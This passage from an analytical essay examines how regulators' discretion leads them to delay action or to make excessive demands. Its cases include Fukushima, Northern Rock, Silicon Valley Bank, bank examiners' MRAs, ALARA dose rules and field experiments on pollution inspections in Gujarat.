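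From 1992, Japanese regulators left it to nuclear companies to prepare voluntarily for accidents more severe than their plants were designed to withstand, such as a long loss of all electrical power. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission told the companies that they did not need to plan for such a power loss, and then asked them to write the justification.

The commission also found that both TEPCO and the safety agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the plant's ground level, about 10 metres above the sea, could cut off all power. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave might reach 15.7 metres. It asked an engineering society to study the question further, built no new defences, and did not show the agency the figure until four days before the accident. The agency knew that TEPCO had done little about the danger, but gave the company no specific instructions.

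The safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it depended heavily on the companies' expertise. TEPCO resisted new requirements because they might interrupt operations and help people who were suing to close its plants. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American regulators required measures to keep fuel cool if much of a plant was destroyed. They told the agency about these measures, but it did not pass them on. The commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

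In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled by three to one that the state did not owe residents compensation. The majority reasoned that a seawall designed for the 2008 estimate would not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. The dissenting judge thought that watertight buildings could have protected the equipment. The majority's reasoning weakens the claim that the regulator's inaction caused the disaster, but not the criticism that the regulator lacked independence.

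Some of TEPCO's doubts about the 2008 estimate may also have been sincere, since seismologists disagreed about the earthquake forecast behind it. But keeping safety measures voluntary, not examining the loss of power and withholding the American advice all saved the companies money. Even without bribes, officials who rely on a company for their facts and work for a ministry that wants it to succeed can come to share its view of what is reasonable. In 2012 Japan moved nuclear safety to a new agency outside the ministry.

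### Northern Rock

A regulator can also fail to act because it barely examines the firms it supervises. Northern Rock was a fast-growing British mortgage bank that got less than a quarter of its funding from ordinary savers. It raised most of the rest in financial markets, which froze in August 2007 during the same panic that hit the conduits. In September the bank needed emergency support from the Bank of England, and savers queued to withdraw their money. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

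Northern Rock's supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), preferred broad principles to detailed rules and concentrated its staff on the firms it considered riskiest. This approach depends on supervisors who know each firm well enough to judge it. The FSA's internal auditors reported in March 2008 that Northern Rock had not had such supervisors. Too few staff had worked on the bank, and responsibility for it had passed between three heads of department. Supervisors had extended the time between full risk assessments to three years. They had not given the bank a programme of risks to correct, though they normally gave one to firms of its size, and they had kept poor records of their meetings with it.

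The auditors also found that supervisors had not pressed the managers hard enough about what would happen if market funding became unavailable. Senior officials had not checked the quality of the supervisors' work. As at Davis-Besse, regulators gave less scrutiny to a firm that seemed well run, which made them less likely to discover its problems.

Northern Rock's capital ratio did not show that the bank was in danger. In June 2007 the FSA allowed the bank to use its own models to calculate its capital requirement. By their results it had capital to spare, and in July it announced a dividend increase of about 30%. The FSA's auditors mostly blamed the agency for failing to follow its own procedures, and did not conclude that supervision by principles was a mistake. But a principle that requires a firm to manage its risks prudently has little effect if nobody checks that the firm is following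 it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

American supervisors examined Silicon Valley Bank much more often. The bank, which served technology companies and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. About 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the unrecorded losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, almost as much as its equity.

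Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the failure on April 28, 2023. It gives roughly this sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | The bank moves to the Federal Reserve's supervisory group for large banks |
| November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings about how the bank manages the risk of running out of cash |
| May 2022 | They issue three findings about the board, risk management and internal audit |
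| August 2022 | They lower the mark for management from 2 to 3 and begin to prepare a formal agreement requiring improvements |
| November 2022 | They issue a finding about the bank's interest-rate modelling |
| March 9, 2023 | Depositors withdraw $42 billion in a day |
| March 10, 2023 | California's regulator closes the bank, with the agreement still unfinished |

The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Yet supervisors had kept its rating for liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, at a satisfactory 2 even after the six findings of November 2021. Barr concluded that supervisors had not understood how serious the problems were and, once they found them, had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

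Barr also blamed looser rules. A 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's 2019 regulations had reduced the requirements for many mid-sized banks and delayed stricter ones as this bank grew. The review estimated that in December 2022 the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets required under the earlier liquidity rule. Supervisors told the reviewers that the change in policy had also put pressure on them to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion, much as NRC managers had wanted proof of a leak.

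However, stricter rules might not have caught the main problem. The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test, which measured how large banks would cope with a hypothetical crisis, assumed that interest rates would fall. The 2018 law also did not stop examiners from acting on the weaknesses they had already found.

Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor who later took over Barr's supervisory post, and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argue instead that examiners spent too much effort on governance, paperwork and internal processes, and too little on an ordinary interest-rate risk visible in the bank's published accounts. American regulators made a similar argument when they limited examiners' powers in 2026.

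The order of the findings partly supports this argument. Examiners criticised the board six months before they issued a finding on interest rates, which had been rising since March 2022. But they had already issued findings on withdrawals, which later destroyed the bank, in November 2021, and did not follow them up forcefully. Better priorities would have helped only if someone had also made the bank act. In 2024 congressional auditors reported that the Federal Reserve's procedures often lacked clear criteria for moving from criticism to stronger measures.

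### Why waiting looked reasonable

The benefit of acting early was always uncertain, but the cost was easy to see. Some rough figures for Davis-Besse show how strongly this can favour delay. At the rate in GAO's figures for a routine refuelling, replacing the plant's electricity for seven weeks would have cost about $27 million. Suppose an accident that damaged the core would have cost $100 billion. On the NRC's estimate, the chance of one in those seven weeks was about 0.000007, so waiting had an expected cost of

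0.000007 × $100 billion = $700,000.

An official who trusted the estimate would have waited. But if corrosion had given the lid a one-in-ten chance of bursting in those weeks, and core damage was as likely to follow as after a broken nozzle, the expected cost was

0.1 × 0.0027 × $100 billion = $27 million,

which is as much as the delay saved. Nobody at the NRC did this calculation, and nobody could have done it well, because the state of the lid was the missing fact. Finding it out required the very shutdown that they were trying to justify.

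Officials who are free to wait also find it hard to hold to a deadline. The NRC had chosen December 31 mainly because it gave owners a practical amount of time, and its staff could not explain why January 1 would be more dangerous. Almost any deadline has the same problem, including the age at which airline pilots must stop flying. If officials have to judge each extra day on its own, they will usually grant it, and the small extensions add up. TEPCO's review of earthquake safety had been due in 2009, but the company put off finishing it until 2016, and the regulator did not enforce the earlier date. The formal agreement with Silicon Valley Bank had no deadline. In the 1980s, American regulators let insolvent savings-and-loan associations stay open for years.

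More information does not always solve this problem. Northern Rock's supervisors knew too little. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had a long list of faults, but there was no point at which they were required to act on it. At Davis-Besse, the resident inspectors knew about the clogged filters and specialists at headquarters knew that acid could corrode steel, but nobody put the two together. In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, the inspector general, Bell (2004), recorded that NRC managers accepted that the agency's work during the plant's 2000 refuelling showed an institutional failure.

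The NRC has since given inspectors more training in spotting leaks and corrosion and changed how it reviews a company's safety culture. These changes should make it easier to recognise another Davis-Besse. They do less to stop a good reputation from reducing scrutiny, because an agency with limited staff has to choose which plants to inspect closely. The NRC could reserve some thorough inspections for plants that nobody suspects, as the French did with their nozzles.

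## How discretion produces arbitrary or excessive demands

Discretion that allows officials to wait also allows them to demand too much. A company can challenge an excessive demand if it knows the reasons for it and can appeal to someone independent. Bank examiners make many of their demands in secret. Nuclear regulators have enforced a duty to reduce radiation doses, and that duty can continue with no clear end.

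### Findings that press a bank without an order

When American examiners find a weakness in a bank, they can report it to the bank's directors as a "matter requiring attention", or MRA, and the bank must correct it. A regulator that wants to impose a formal order on an unwilling bank normally has to offer a hearing. The bank can appeal to a court, and the public can usually read the result. An MRA is not a formal order and involves none of these steps, and the bank is not allowed to publish it.

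Banks comply largely because examiners influence other decisions that matter to them. Suppose examiners tell a bank to spend $2 million on documentation that would prevent only $500,000 of losses. The bank also wants approval for a merger worth $10 million, and its managers think a dispute would raise the chance of a refusal by 30 percentage points. Resisting would cost the bank

0.3 × $10 million = $3 million

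on average, so it spends the $2 million. The examiners do not have to threaten anything, and may not even know that the managers are worried.

A bank can appeal an examiner's finding to the examiner's own agency. In August 2026 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, opened a separate appeals office. Three officials with experience in supervision and banking run it, according to *FDIC launches supervisory appeals panel* (Sanneh, 2026). They may be more independent than the examiners' own managers, but they still work for the FDIC.

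Findings can also stay open after a bank has fixed the problem. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up on Safety and* (2026) examined findings from reviews that compared several large or foreign banks. For most of these findings, staff took several months to confirm the fix after the bank submitted its evidence.

One supporter of reform complained that MRAs had moved decisions from public rulemaking to private supervision, one bank at a time. This describes the process fairly, but secrecy makes it hard to know how often the demands were unreasonable. Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026) explains that the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, have proposed letting banks share some confidential information without permission.

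### Reputation risk and closed accounts

Reputation risk is the danger that a bank will lose customers or funding because of bad publicity. The danger is real, but an official who dislikes a lawful business can describe almost any dealings with it as a risk to the bank's reputation. Critics say regulators used this argument to cut lawful customers off from banks.

In 2011 the FDIC published a list of about 30 types of merchant that it associated with high-risk payments. The list included Ponzi schemes alongside lawful businesses such as payday lenders and sellers of firearms and tobacco. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment companies that handled money for fraudulent merchants. Payday lenders complained that banks were closing their accounts. The FDIC withdrew its list in 2014.

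The documents support part of the charge. Emails released by a House committee showed a regional FDIC director writing that he could not stand payday lending. In 2015 the FDIC's inspector general found no evidence that the agency had used the list to target banks, but found that its staff had given the impression of disapproving of payday lenders. A second, more damaging report in 2016 found that FDIC officials had used threats to press three banks to stop making loans against customers' expected tax refunds. The agency had never issued specific guidance against these loans.

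No court decided whether regulators had campaigned against payday lenders. The lenders sued the regulators in 2014, and in 2017 the judge refused a preliminary injunction because the lenders had not shown that they were likely to win. The FDIC settled in 2019 without paying damages and acknowledged that some employees had acted against its policies.

The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had urged banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the National Rifle Association. According to the association, she also privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it cut its ties with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that such coercion would violate the right to free speech, but did not decide whether it had happened. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo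 was immune from the claim.

Cryptocurrency companies have made this charge most recently. In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC sent letters to about two dozen banks, asking them to pause cryptocurrency activities or not to start them. The letters became public after a lawsuit backed by Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FDIC's inspector general had already found that the agency did not tell the banks how long its reviews would take or what would end them. This is good evidence that the demands were open-ended. But the letters do not show that the FDIC ordered banks to close cryptocurrency companies' accounts, because they mostly concerned services that the banks themselves wanted to offer.

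The number of account closures that regulators caused remains disputed. Banks also drop customers because they fear fraud or money-laundering penalties, or because an account loses money, and they are not allowed to reveal what an examiner told them. In December 2025 the OCC reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to several lawful industries, but that finding does not establish whether officials caused the restrictions.

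Regulators have responded by dropping the concept of reputation risk. The Federal Reserve removed it from its examinations in June 2025 and proposed in February 2026 to write the change into its regulations, according to its *Regulatory Developments* (2026).

### The new limits on bank examiners

Since 1966, regulators have been able to order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", but Congress never defined the phrase. On November 2, 2026, a joint OCC and FDIC rule took effect that defines it by regulation for the first time. The same rule limits when examiners may issue an MRA. Many courts had relied on a description that a banking official, John Horne, gave Congress in 1966. OCC (2026) sets out the new tests, which compare with Horne's as follows:

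| | How likely the harm must be | What kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Horne's description | Possible | Abnormal risk, loss or damage to the bank, its shareholders or the insurance fund |
| Unsafe or unsound practice | Likely, or it has already happened | Material harm to the bank's finances, or a material risk of loss to the insurance fund |
| MRA | Reasonably to be expected in current or foreseeable conditions, or it has already happened | The same as for an unsafe or unsound practice |

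Under all three tests, the bank must also have departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, so a risky loan made prudently meets none of them. Harm to a bank's finances means harm to its capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market movements. Damage to its reputation counts only if it affects these.

Examiners can still mention lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", but the bank does not have to correct them or tell its directors about them. Examiners may not demand a plan for correcting them, track whether the bank acts on them, or turn an observation into an MRA merely because the bank ignored it. A bank's failure to correct an MRA is not by itself an unsafe or unsound practice.

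The rule has several exceptions:

- **Violations of law.** Examiners may issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking law without showing financial harm. The agencies intend to do so only for substantive violations, such as repeated ones, self-dealing by insiders, or those that do more than minimal harm to customers. They can still require a bank to correct other violations.
- **Individuals.** The new definition does not apply to cases against bankers personally. Otherwise an employee of a very large bank could cause a sizeable loss that was still too small to matter to the bank as a whole.
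- **Riskier banks.** The amount of harm that counts as material falls as a bank's size, complexity and other risks increase.

The rule binds officials, but much of it is written as a principle. The agencies considered defining "likely" as a probability of 10% or 51% but chose not to set a number. They also declined to set an amount for "material" harm or a period within which the harm must be likely to occur.

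That last choice matters a great deal. Suppose a practice has a 5% chance each year of ruining a bank. Few people would call ruin likely within a year. Over ten years, however, the chance is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, or 40%,

and over 20 years it is 64%. The agencies want examiners to choose the period case by case, considering how severe the harm would be. A determined examiner could therefore use the rule to act against many remote dangers, and a cautious one could use it to justify doing nothing.

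Examiners can also use ratings to get around the limits. They are not allowed to criticise a bank for ignoring an observation, but they may use the facts behind it to support a lower rating, which, like an MRA, can affect a merger. In May 2026 regulators proposed focusing ratings on material financial risk too, which would leave less room to do this.

### Whether examiners will now act too late

Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, thinks the new limits on bank supervisors will delay action until the damage is hard to prevent. In *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, Barr (2025) argues that before bad management affects a bank's capital or liquidity, it usually shows up in inconsistent procedures, unclear responsibilities and warnings that never reach senior managers. He gives the example of a bank with very poor controls against money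 laundering, which might not receive a matter requiring attention (MRA) until it had broken the law or was heading for a material loss.

The example is weaker than it sounds because American law already requires banks to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme, and a very poor programme may break that law. The objection is stronger for weaknesses that no law covers, such as a board's failure to understand the bank's risks.

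The OCC and FDIC reply that their experience does not support treating policies and procedures as early signs of financial trouble, and that commenters had not demonstrated the link. But Barr cites a 2021 OCC working paper by Gaul and Jones, which found that examiners' ratings of management help predict a bank's later risk and performance. Those ratings cover much more than paperwork, so the paper does not justify every finding about documentation, but it is evidence against waiting for the financial figures to get worse.

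The agencies also say that examiners could have used the new MRA test at Silicon Valley Bank, because a sharp rise in interest rates was foreseeable throughout 2022. That is plausible, but the supervisors' main difficulty was getting the bank to act on findings they had already made. Under the new rule, supervisors can no longer argue for a formal order on the grounds that a bank ignored an MRA.

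The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has moved in the same direction. In November 2025 it changed its ratings so that a large bank with some serious weaknesses can still count as well managed, and it dropped the presumption that a large bank with significant deficiencies will face enforcement action. It planned to review every open MRA by the end of June 2026 and downgrade those that did not concern meaningful risks, according to Forvis Mazars' *FINREG Focus* (2026). It also planned to cut its supervision staff in Washington by 30% by the end of 2026. Barr also objected to a plan to let a bank's own auditors decide whether the bank had fixed a problem.

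Patomak's *Vice Chair Bowman Elaborates on Supervisory Priorities and Examination Approach* reports that Bowman, Barr's successor as head of supervision, wants less attention to paperwork but still considers cybersecurity an important non-financial risk. FDIC chairman Travis Hill describes the joint rule as a way to focus supervision without weakening it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators in October to scrap the limits, partly because AI is increasing the risks to banks.

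Gayed (2026) reports in *Most Open Bank Exam Criticisms Are Going Away. Small Banks Win* that the FDIC reviewed all its open criticisms, concluded that "a large majority" did not meet the new test, and is closing them. The FDIC did not publish a count. The OCC expects its banks to save more than $100 million a year. It concedes that the narrower test could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, but thinks this unlikely.

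The Federal Reserve's changes have had longer to work. *Deregulating in a Financial Boom* (Barr, 2026) reports that the largest banks had about half as many matters requiring attention (MRAs) at the end of 2025 as in 2024, and that the share of large banks rated well managed has doubled since the end of 2024. *Federal Reserve Reports Decline in Open Supervisory Findings Across All Bank Portfolios* (National Law Review, 2025) says the Federal Reserve attributed the fall in findings partly to banks' own repairs. Neither figure shows whether banks have become safer or more dangerous, because the Federal Reserve changed what examiners write up and how they grade it. A useful test would compare the banks that get into trouble during a period of stress with the findings that examiners closed.

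### Radiation doses without a stopping point

Nuclear regulators can make excessive demands for a different reason. They generally assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the radiation dose and that even the smallest dose carries some risk. Under this assumption, called the linear no-threshold model, every reduction in dose lowers the risk. The American Institute of Physics explains that this model is the basis of the US requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA).

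A hypothetical plant shows how much depends on the word "reasonably". Its workers together receive 100 person-rem a year. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and ten people who each receive 1 rem receive 10 person-rem in total.) Each halving of the dose costs $100,000 a year, and avoiding 1 person-rem is worth $5,000, close to the value the NRC uses.

| Halving | Dose avoided (person-rem) | Benefit | Cost |
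|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| Second | 25 | $125,000 | $100,000 |
| Third | 12.5 | $62,500 | $100,000 |
| Fourth | 6.25 | $31,250 | $100,000 |
| Fifth | 3.125 | $15,625 | $100,000 |

The plant should stop after two halvings, which produce a net gain of $175,000. If the regulator demands every measure that costs up to ten times its benefit, the plant must continue through the fifth halving. It then spends $500,000 for benefits of about $484,000, so the whole programme costs slightly more than it is worth. If nobody puts a value on the dose, an inspector can always ask for another halving.

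The American definition of ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") requires operators to consider cost, and in 1975 the NRC adopted a test of $1,000 per person-rem for equipment that reduces releases from reactors. But an inspector who sees that one plant has reached a lower dose can easily conclude that the same dose is reasonably achievable everywhere.

### The British review

British operators have a similar duty to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Traditionally, they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This test deliberately favours safety, much as the factor of ten does in the example. In 2025 the prime minister asked John Fingleton, an economist, to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) proposes radical reform and criticises a duty that "functions as a ratchet" (quoted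 in Nuclear Engineering International) and requires ever lower doses even when the benefits are negligible.

The review's best-known example with a cost figure is fish protection at Hinkley Point C, a plant under construction in Somerset that will draw cooling water from the sea. The protection measures there cost about £700 million. One of them, an underwater loudspeaker system, is estimated to save an average of one salmon every 12 years and more than 500 twaite shad, another protected fish, every year. Conservation groups think these estimates are far too low.

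This demand also came from environmental law, not from the nuclear safety regulator. EDF, the plant's owner, appealed against the loudspeaker requirement, and the environment secretary rejected the appeal in 2022 after a public inquiry. EDF therefore had the publicly stated reasons and outside review that a bank with an MRA lacks, but still faced a demand that the taskforce considered disproportionate.

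*ALARA in action*, a blog post by Devanney, a critic of the ALARA principle, describes a British ventilation requirement for a proposed reactor. The requirement would have spared the hypothetical most exposed person used in the calculation a radiation dose about as large as that from eating a banana. Devanney thinks the regulator could not easily drop the requirement, because companies that had already met it could complain of favouritism.

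The taskforce wants a broader test of whether a measure is proportionate to the risk. The law firm Burges Salmon points out in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* that it had proposed essentially the same test. In the example above, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would end the programme after two halvings. But officials would still have to choose a value for a person-rem and decide how much extra to spend when the estimates are uncertain.

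The campaign group Stop Sizewell C questioned the taskforce's neutrality in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025). It argued that the interim report undermined confidence in regulators by calling the regulatory system "not fit for purpose", and that the taskforce treated contested opinions about the benefits of nuclear power as facts. Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition*, by a safety consultant, accepts that caution can make designs more complex and costly, but also describes a case in which the regulator was right to reject a design. The interim report found that companies were reluctant to argue with the regulator, so some of the excess may come from companies that offer more than the law requires.

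### The American proposal on doses

The NRC's July 2026 proposal would remove ALARA from its regulations but keep the no-threshold model. Executive Order 14300 had directed the agency to reconsider both and to consider fixed limits instead. According to the order, ALARA and the no-threshold model led to protection against radiation "below naturally occurring levels". The NRC kept the model because it found no scientific support for a dose below which radiation is definitely safe (Holland & Knight, 2026).

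Dose limits for workers and the public would stay the same. *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, from the American Nuclear Society, says the NRC would raise a limit on releases from plants and make it simpler to permit higher doses in special circumstances. Plants could keep their current programmes. Ho Nieh, the agency's chairman, says the change would remove only "unnecessary ambiguity". The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Energy Department, which regulates its own sites, went further in January and dropped ALARA without a direct replacement.

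The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points to the tension in this position. If every dose carries some risk, a worker just below the limit still benefits from a lower dose. The legal limit for workers is 5 rem a year. On the usual estimate that each rem adds about 0.0005 to the risk of a fatal cancer, a worker who received the maximum for 20 years would have an added risk of

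5 × 20 × 0.0005 = 0.05, or 5%.

Actual doses are far lower, partly because ALARA has made plants plan their work carefully. The NRC's defined thresholds would keep some of this pressure on plants. A required dollar value per person-rem would also remove the ambiguity, and plants would still have to adopt cheap measures that prevent large doses.

### The backfit rule

The NRC already has a check on excessive demands for existing reactors. Under the backfit rule, section 50.109 of its regulations, the agency generally cannot require a change to a licensed plant's equipment, design or procedures unless it shows that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justifies the cost. A measure with a tiny benefit fails even if the benefit exceeds the cost. The rule also applies when staff reinterpret an existing regulation.

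The NRC does not have to meet these tests if a change is necessary for adequate protection or brings a plant into compliance with existing requirements. The first exception reflects a 1987 decision in which an appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it could have let the agency consider costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC rewrote the rule the following year.

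Under the compliance exception, NRC staff do not have to show that a change is worth its cost if they call the problem a failure to comply. They used this exception in 2015, when they told Exelon that its analysis of certain safety valves at the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois broke existing requirements. The agency had accepted that analysis years earlier. Exelon lost its first appeal within the agency, then appealed to the NRC's most senior staff official. He ruled for the company in 2016 because staff had adopted a new position, not uncovered an old violation. Banks can rarely point to an earlier official decision in this way, because "prudent operation" has no published list of requirements.

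The backfit rule requires more of officials than the new bank rule does, because they must compare benefits with costs. It is also narrower, because it protects companies that already have a licence and does little for an applicant whose reviewers keep asking for more analysis. Even a plant owner with a licence may agree to a change that the NRC could not have imposed, to keep good relations with inspectors.

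The check can also block useful demands. After the Fukushima accident, NRC staff recommended that 31 American reactors of similar types install filters on the vents that relieve pressure during a severe accident. The filters would trap much of the radioactive material and cost roughly $15 million each. The staff could not show with figures alone that the benefits exceeded the costs, so they relied partly on arguments they could not quantify, such as the value of an extra layer of protection. In 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents and asked for more study of the filters, and in 2015 they decided not to require them. That decision may have been right, but it depended on estimates of very rare accidents. If such an estimate leaves out a hazard, as the one for Davis-Besse left out corrosion, it also understates the benefit of upgrades that protect against that hazard.

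## Measured effects of letting inspectors and auditors judge

Davis-Besse, Silicon Valley Bank and Operation Choke Point are well known because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how well officials usually judge. Researchers can measure that better when chance or the law, rather than officials or firms, decides who gets which treatment. They have done so with polluting factories in India and small banks in the United States.

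### Choosing which plants to inspect

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, in western India, enforces numerical limits on air and water pollution from factories. Its officials choose which plants to visit and how to respond to violations. In 2008, they found pollution above the limit at about 36% of the plants later included in a study, and issued fewer than eight closure orders for every 100 plants.

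*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that began in 2009 with the board and 960 plants. The researchers picked half the plants at random and roughly doubled how often inspectors visited them. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which inspections were extra. At the end, a survey team measured pollution at the plants and kept its readings from the board.

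The extra inspections had little effect. At plants that got no special treatment, about 61% of the survey's readings were within the legal limit. The extra inspections raised that share by 3.7 percentage points, with a margin of error running from slightly below zero to almost 8 points. Most of the improvement came from plants that would otherwise have been just over the limit, according to *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary of the research from Microeconomic Insights.

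Most plants had installed the filters and scrubbers that the board required, and these worked well when someone ran them. But running them cost money, and officials seldom punished anyone except the worst polluters. Even when a plant's latest reading was more than five times the limit, they dropped the matter roughly 70% of the times they could have acted. An average plant therefore had little to fear from another visit, and the board already visited many of the worst plants often.

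An invented example shows why it matters which plants inspectors visit. Suppose a very dirty plant would spend $3,000 a year to run its pollution-control equipment, and each inspection with the equipment off costs it $600 in expected penalties. With two inspections a year, it expects to pay $1,200 in penalties, so it leaves the equipment off. With ten, it would expect to pay $6,000, so it runs the equipment. If the board spreads 50 inspections evenly over 25 such plants, each gets two and none cleans up, but if it concentrates them on five plants, all five do. Ten visits to a mildly dirty plant would be wasted, because officials would not penalise it.

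Duflo and colleagues built a model on this logic and fitted it to the experiment. They found that the board concentrated its own inspections on the plants that looked dirtiest, which might get ten a year, while half the plants could expect less than one. In the model, inspections that the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

The board managed this with very little information. The model divides the differences in pollution that region and a few other factors leave unexplained into a part the board can detect and a part it cannot. Duflo and colleagues put the standard deviations of the two parts at 0.111 and 0.866, so the board could detect only

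0.111² ÷ (0.111² + 0.866²) = 0.016, or about 2%,

of the variance. Its readings came from a couple of spot checks a year, each lasting about half an hour. In the model, poor information is a reason to concentrate inspections more, because the board can be reasonably confident only about the plants that look worst.

Officials seem to have known things about plants that were not in their readings. In the year after the survey, plants that the survey team had measured at five or more times the limit got about 0.67 more inspections than plants within the limit, compared with an average of 1.4. The board had not seen the survey's results, and the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the board's own recent readings. The estimate is imprecise, but it is some evidence that inspectors pick up on smells, complaints or local reputation. A formula could also concentrate inspections,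 for example by sending inspectors wherever the last reading was high, but a formula based on those readings would leave out this other information.

The threefold advantage comes from a simulation. The experiment had no third group of plants that received extra inspections chosen by officials, which would have tested the advantage directly. The model also assumes that the board aims its inspections at reducing pollution. It allows for plants paying bribes during inspections, but not for inspectors choosing plants because those plants pay large bribes.

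Better measurement might help more than either method of choosing which plants to inspect. Monitors fixed to a chimney can report pollution continuously, but according to Microeconomic Insights, India's pollution limits apply to samples taken in person. The board might therefore be unable to punish a plant based on monitor readings until lawmakers change the rules.

### Judging what an examination finds

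Inspectors who reach the right firm still have to judge how serious its problems are. American banks are unusually good for studying that judgment, because state and federal examiners take turns rating the same bank on the same 1-to-5 scale.

State and federal bank regulators are hard to compare because banks can choose between a state and a national charter, and a risky bank might seek out a lenient regulator. But a 1994 law led state and federal agencies to alternate their examinations of many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months, and these banks cannot choose which agency examines them next. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings each bank received from state and federal examiners from 1996 to 2010.

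If the two sets of examiners judged alike, each would make about half of the changes. In fact federal examiners made most of the downgrades, and state examiners made slightly more of the upgrades:

| Change in rating | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades at banks shared with the Federal Reserve | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades at banks shared with the FDIC | 60% | 40% |
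| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

A typical bank's rating got worse after a federal examination and partly recovered after the next state one. Federal and state ratings differed most on management, the most subjective component. Banks also reported more capital, more bad loans and lower profits in the periods after federal examinations, although their lending grew at the same rate. Some of these changes began shortly before the federal examiners were due. If banks cleaned up their accounts for the stricter examiners, the real difference in standards was larger than the ratings suggest.

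In the earlier model of a fallible official, the rotation measures only the gap between the state and federal examiners' biases, so the state examiners could be unbiased and the federal ones too harsh. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at how the banks fared later. States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and more of their banks could not repay government aid from the 2008 crisis. A bank was also more likely to fail later if the state had rated it much more leniently than the federal agency had.

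This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because no rotation determined which states got lenient examiners and which got strict ones. State examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high, and a bad local economy also causes banks to fail, so some of the failures would have happened under any examiner. The link for individual banks is more persuasive, but part of it may exist because banks whose condition was hard to judge were riskier for that reason.

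Of the explanations the researchers tested for the leniency, concern for the local economy mattered most. State agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. In their first draft, in January 2012, the researchers partly blamed capture by the industry, but in the published version, Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there. An honest examiner can still be consistently lenient out of worry about what a downgrade will do to a struggling town.

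The Conference of State Bank Supervisors objected strongly to the first draft in a letter to the researchers (CSBS 2012). It argued that state and federal examiners share findings, often work side by side and usually agree on a joint rating in joint examinations, so nobody can attribute a rating to one agency. It denied that a harsher rating is more likely to be correct, since state examiners may know that a local downturn is less serious than it looks from Washington. It also called the suggestion of capture insulting and unsupported.

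The objection about joint work is weaker than the one about correctness. Examiners who consult each other should give more similar ratings, which would hide a difference in standards rather than create one. Agarwal and colleagues got the same results when they left out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which the two agencies examine together. Comparing ratings alone cannot answer the objection about correctness. Two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve banks when they wrote the draft, and the Federal Reserve was one of the agencies they found to be tougher.

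### Auditors whom the audited company pays

Governments sometimes leave inspection to private auditors because they lack staff. In Gujarat, many plants had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state pollution board. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years at 473 of the plants in the inspection experiment. They left 240 plants under the old system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff revisited some plants unannounced to repeat the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy.

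Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the limit when the true figure was usually higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the usual spread between plants.

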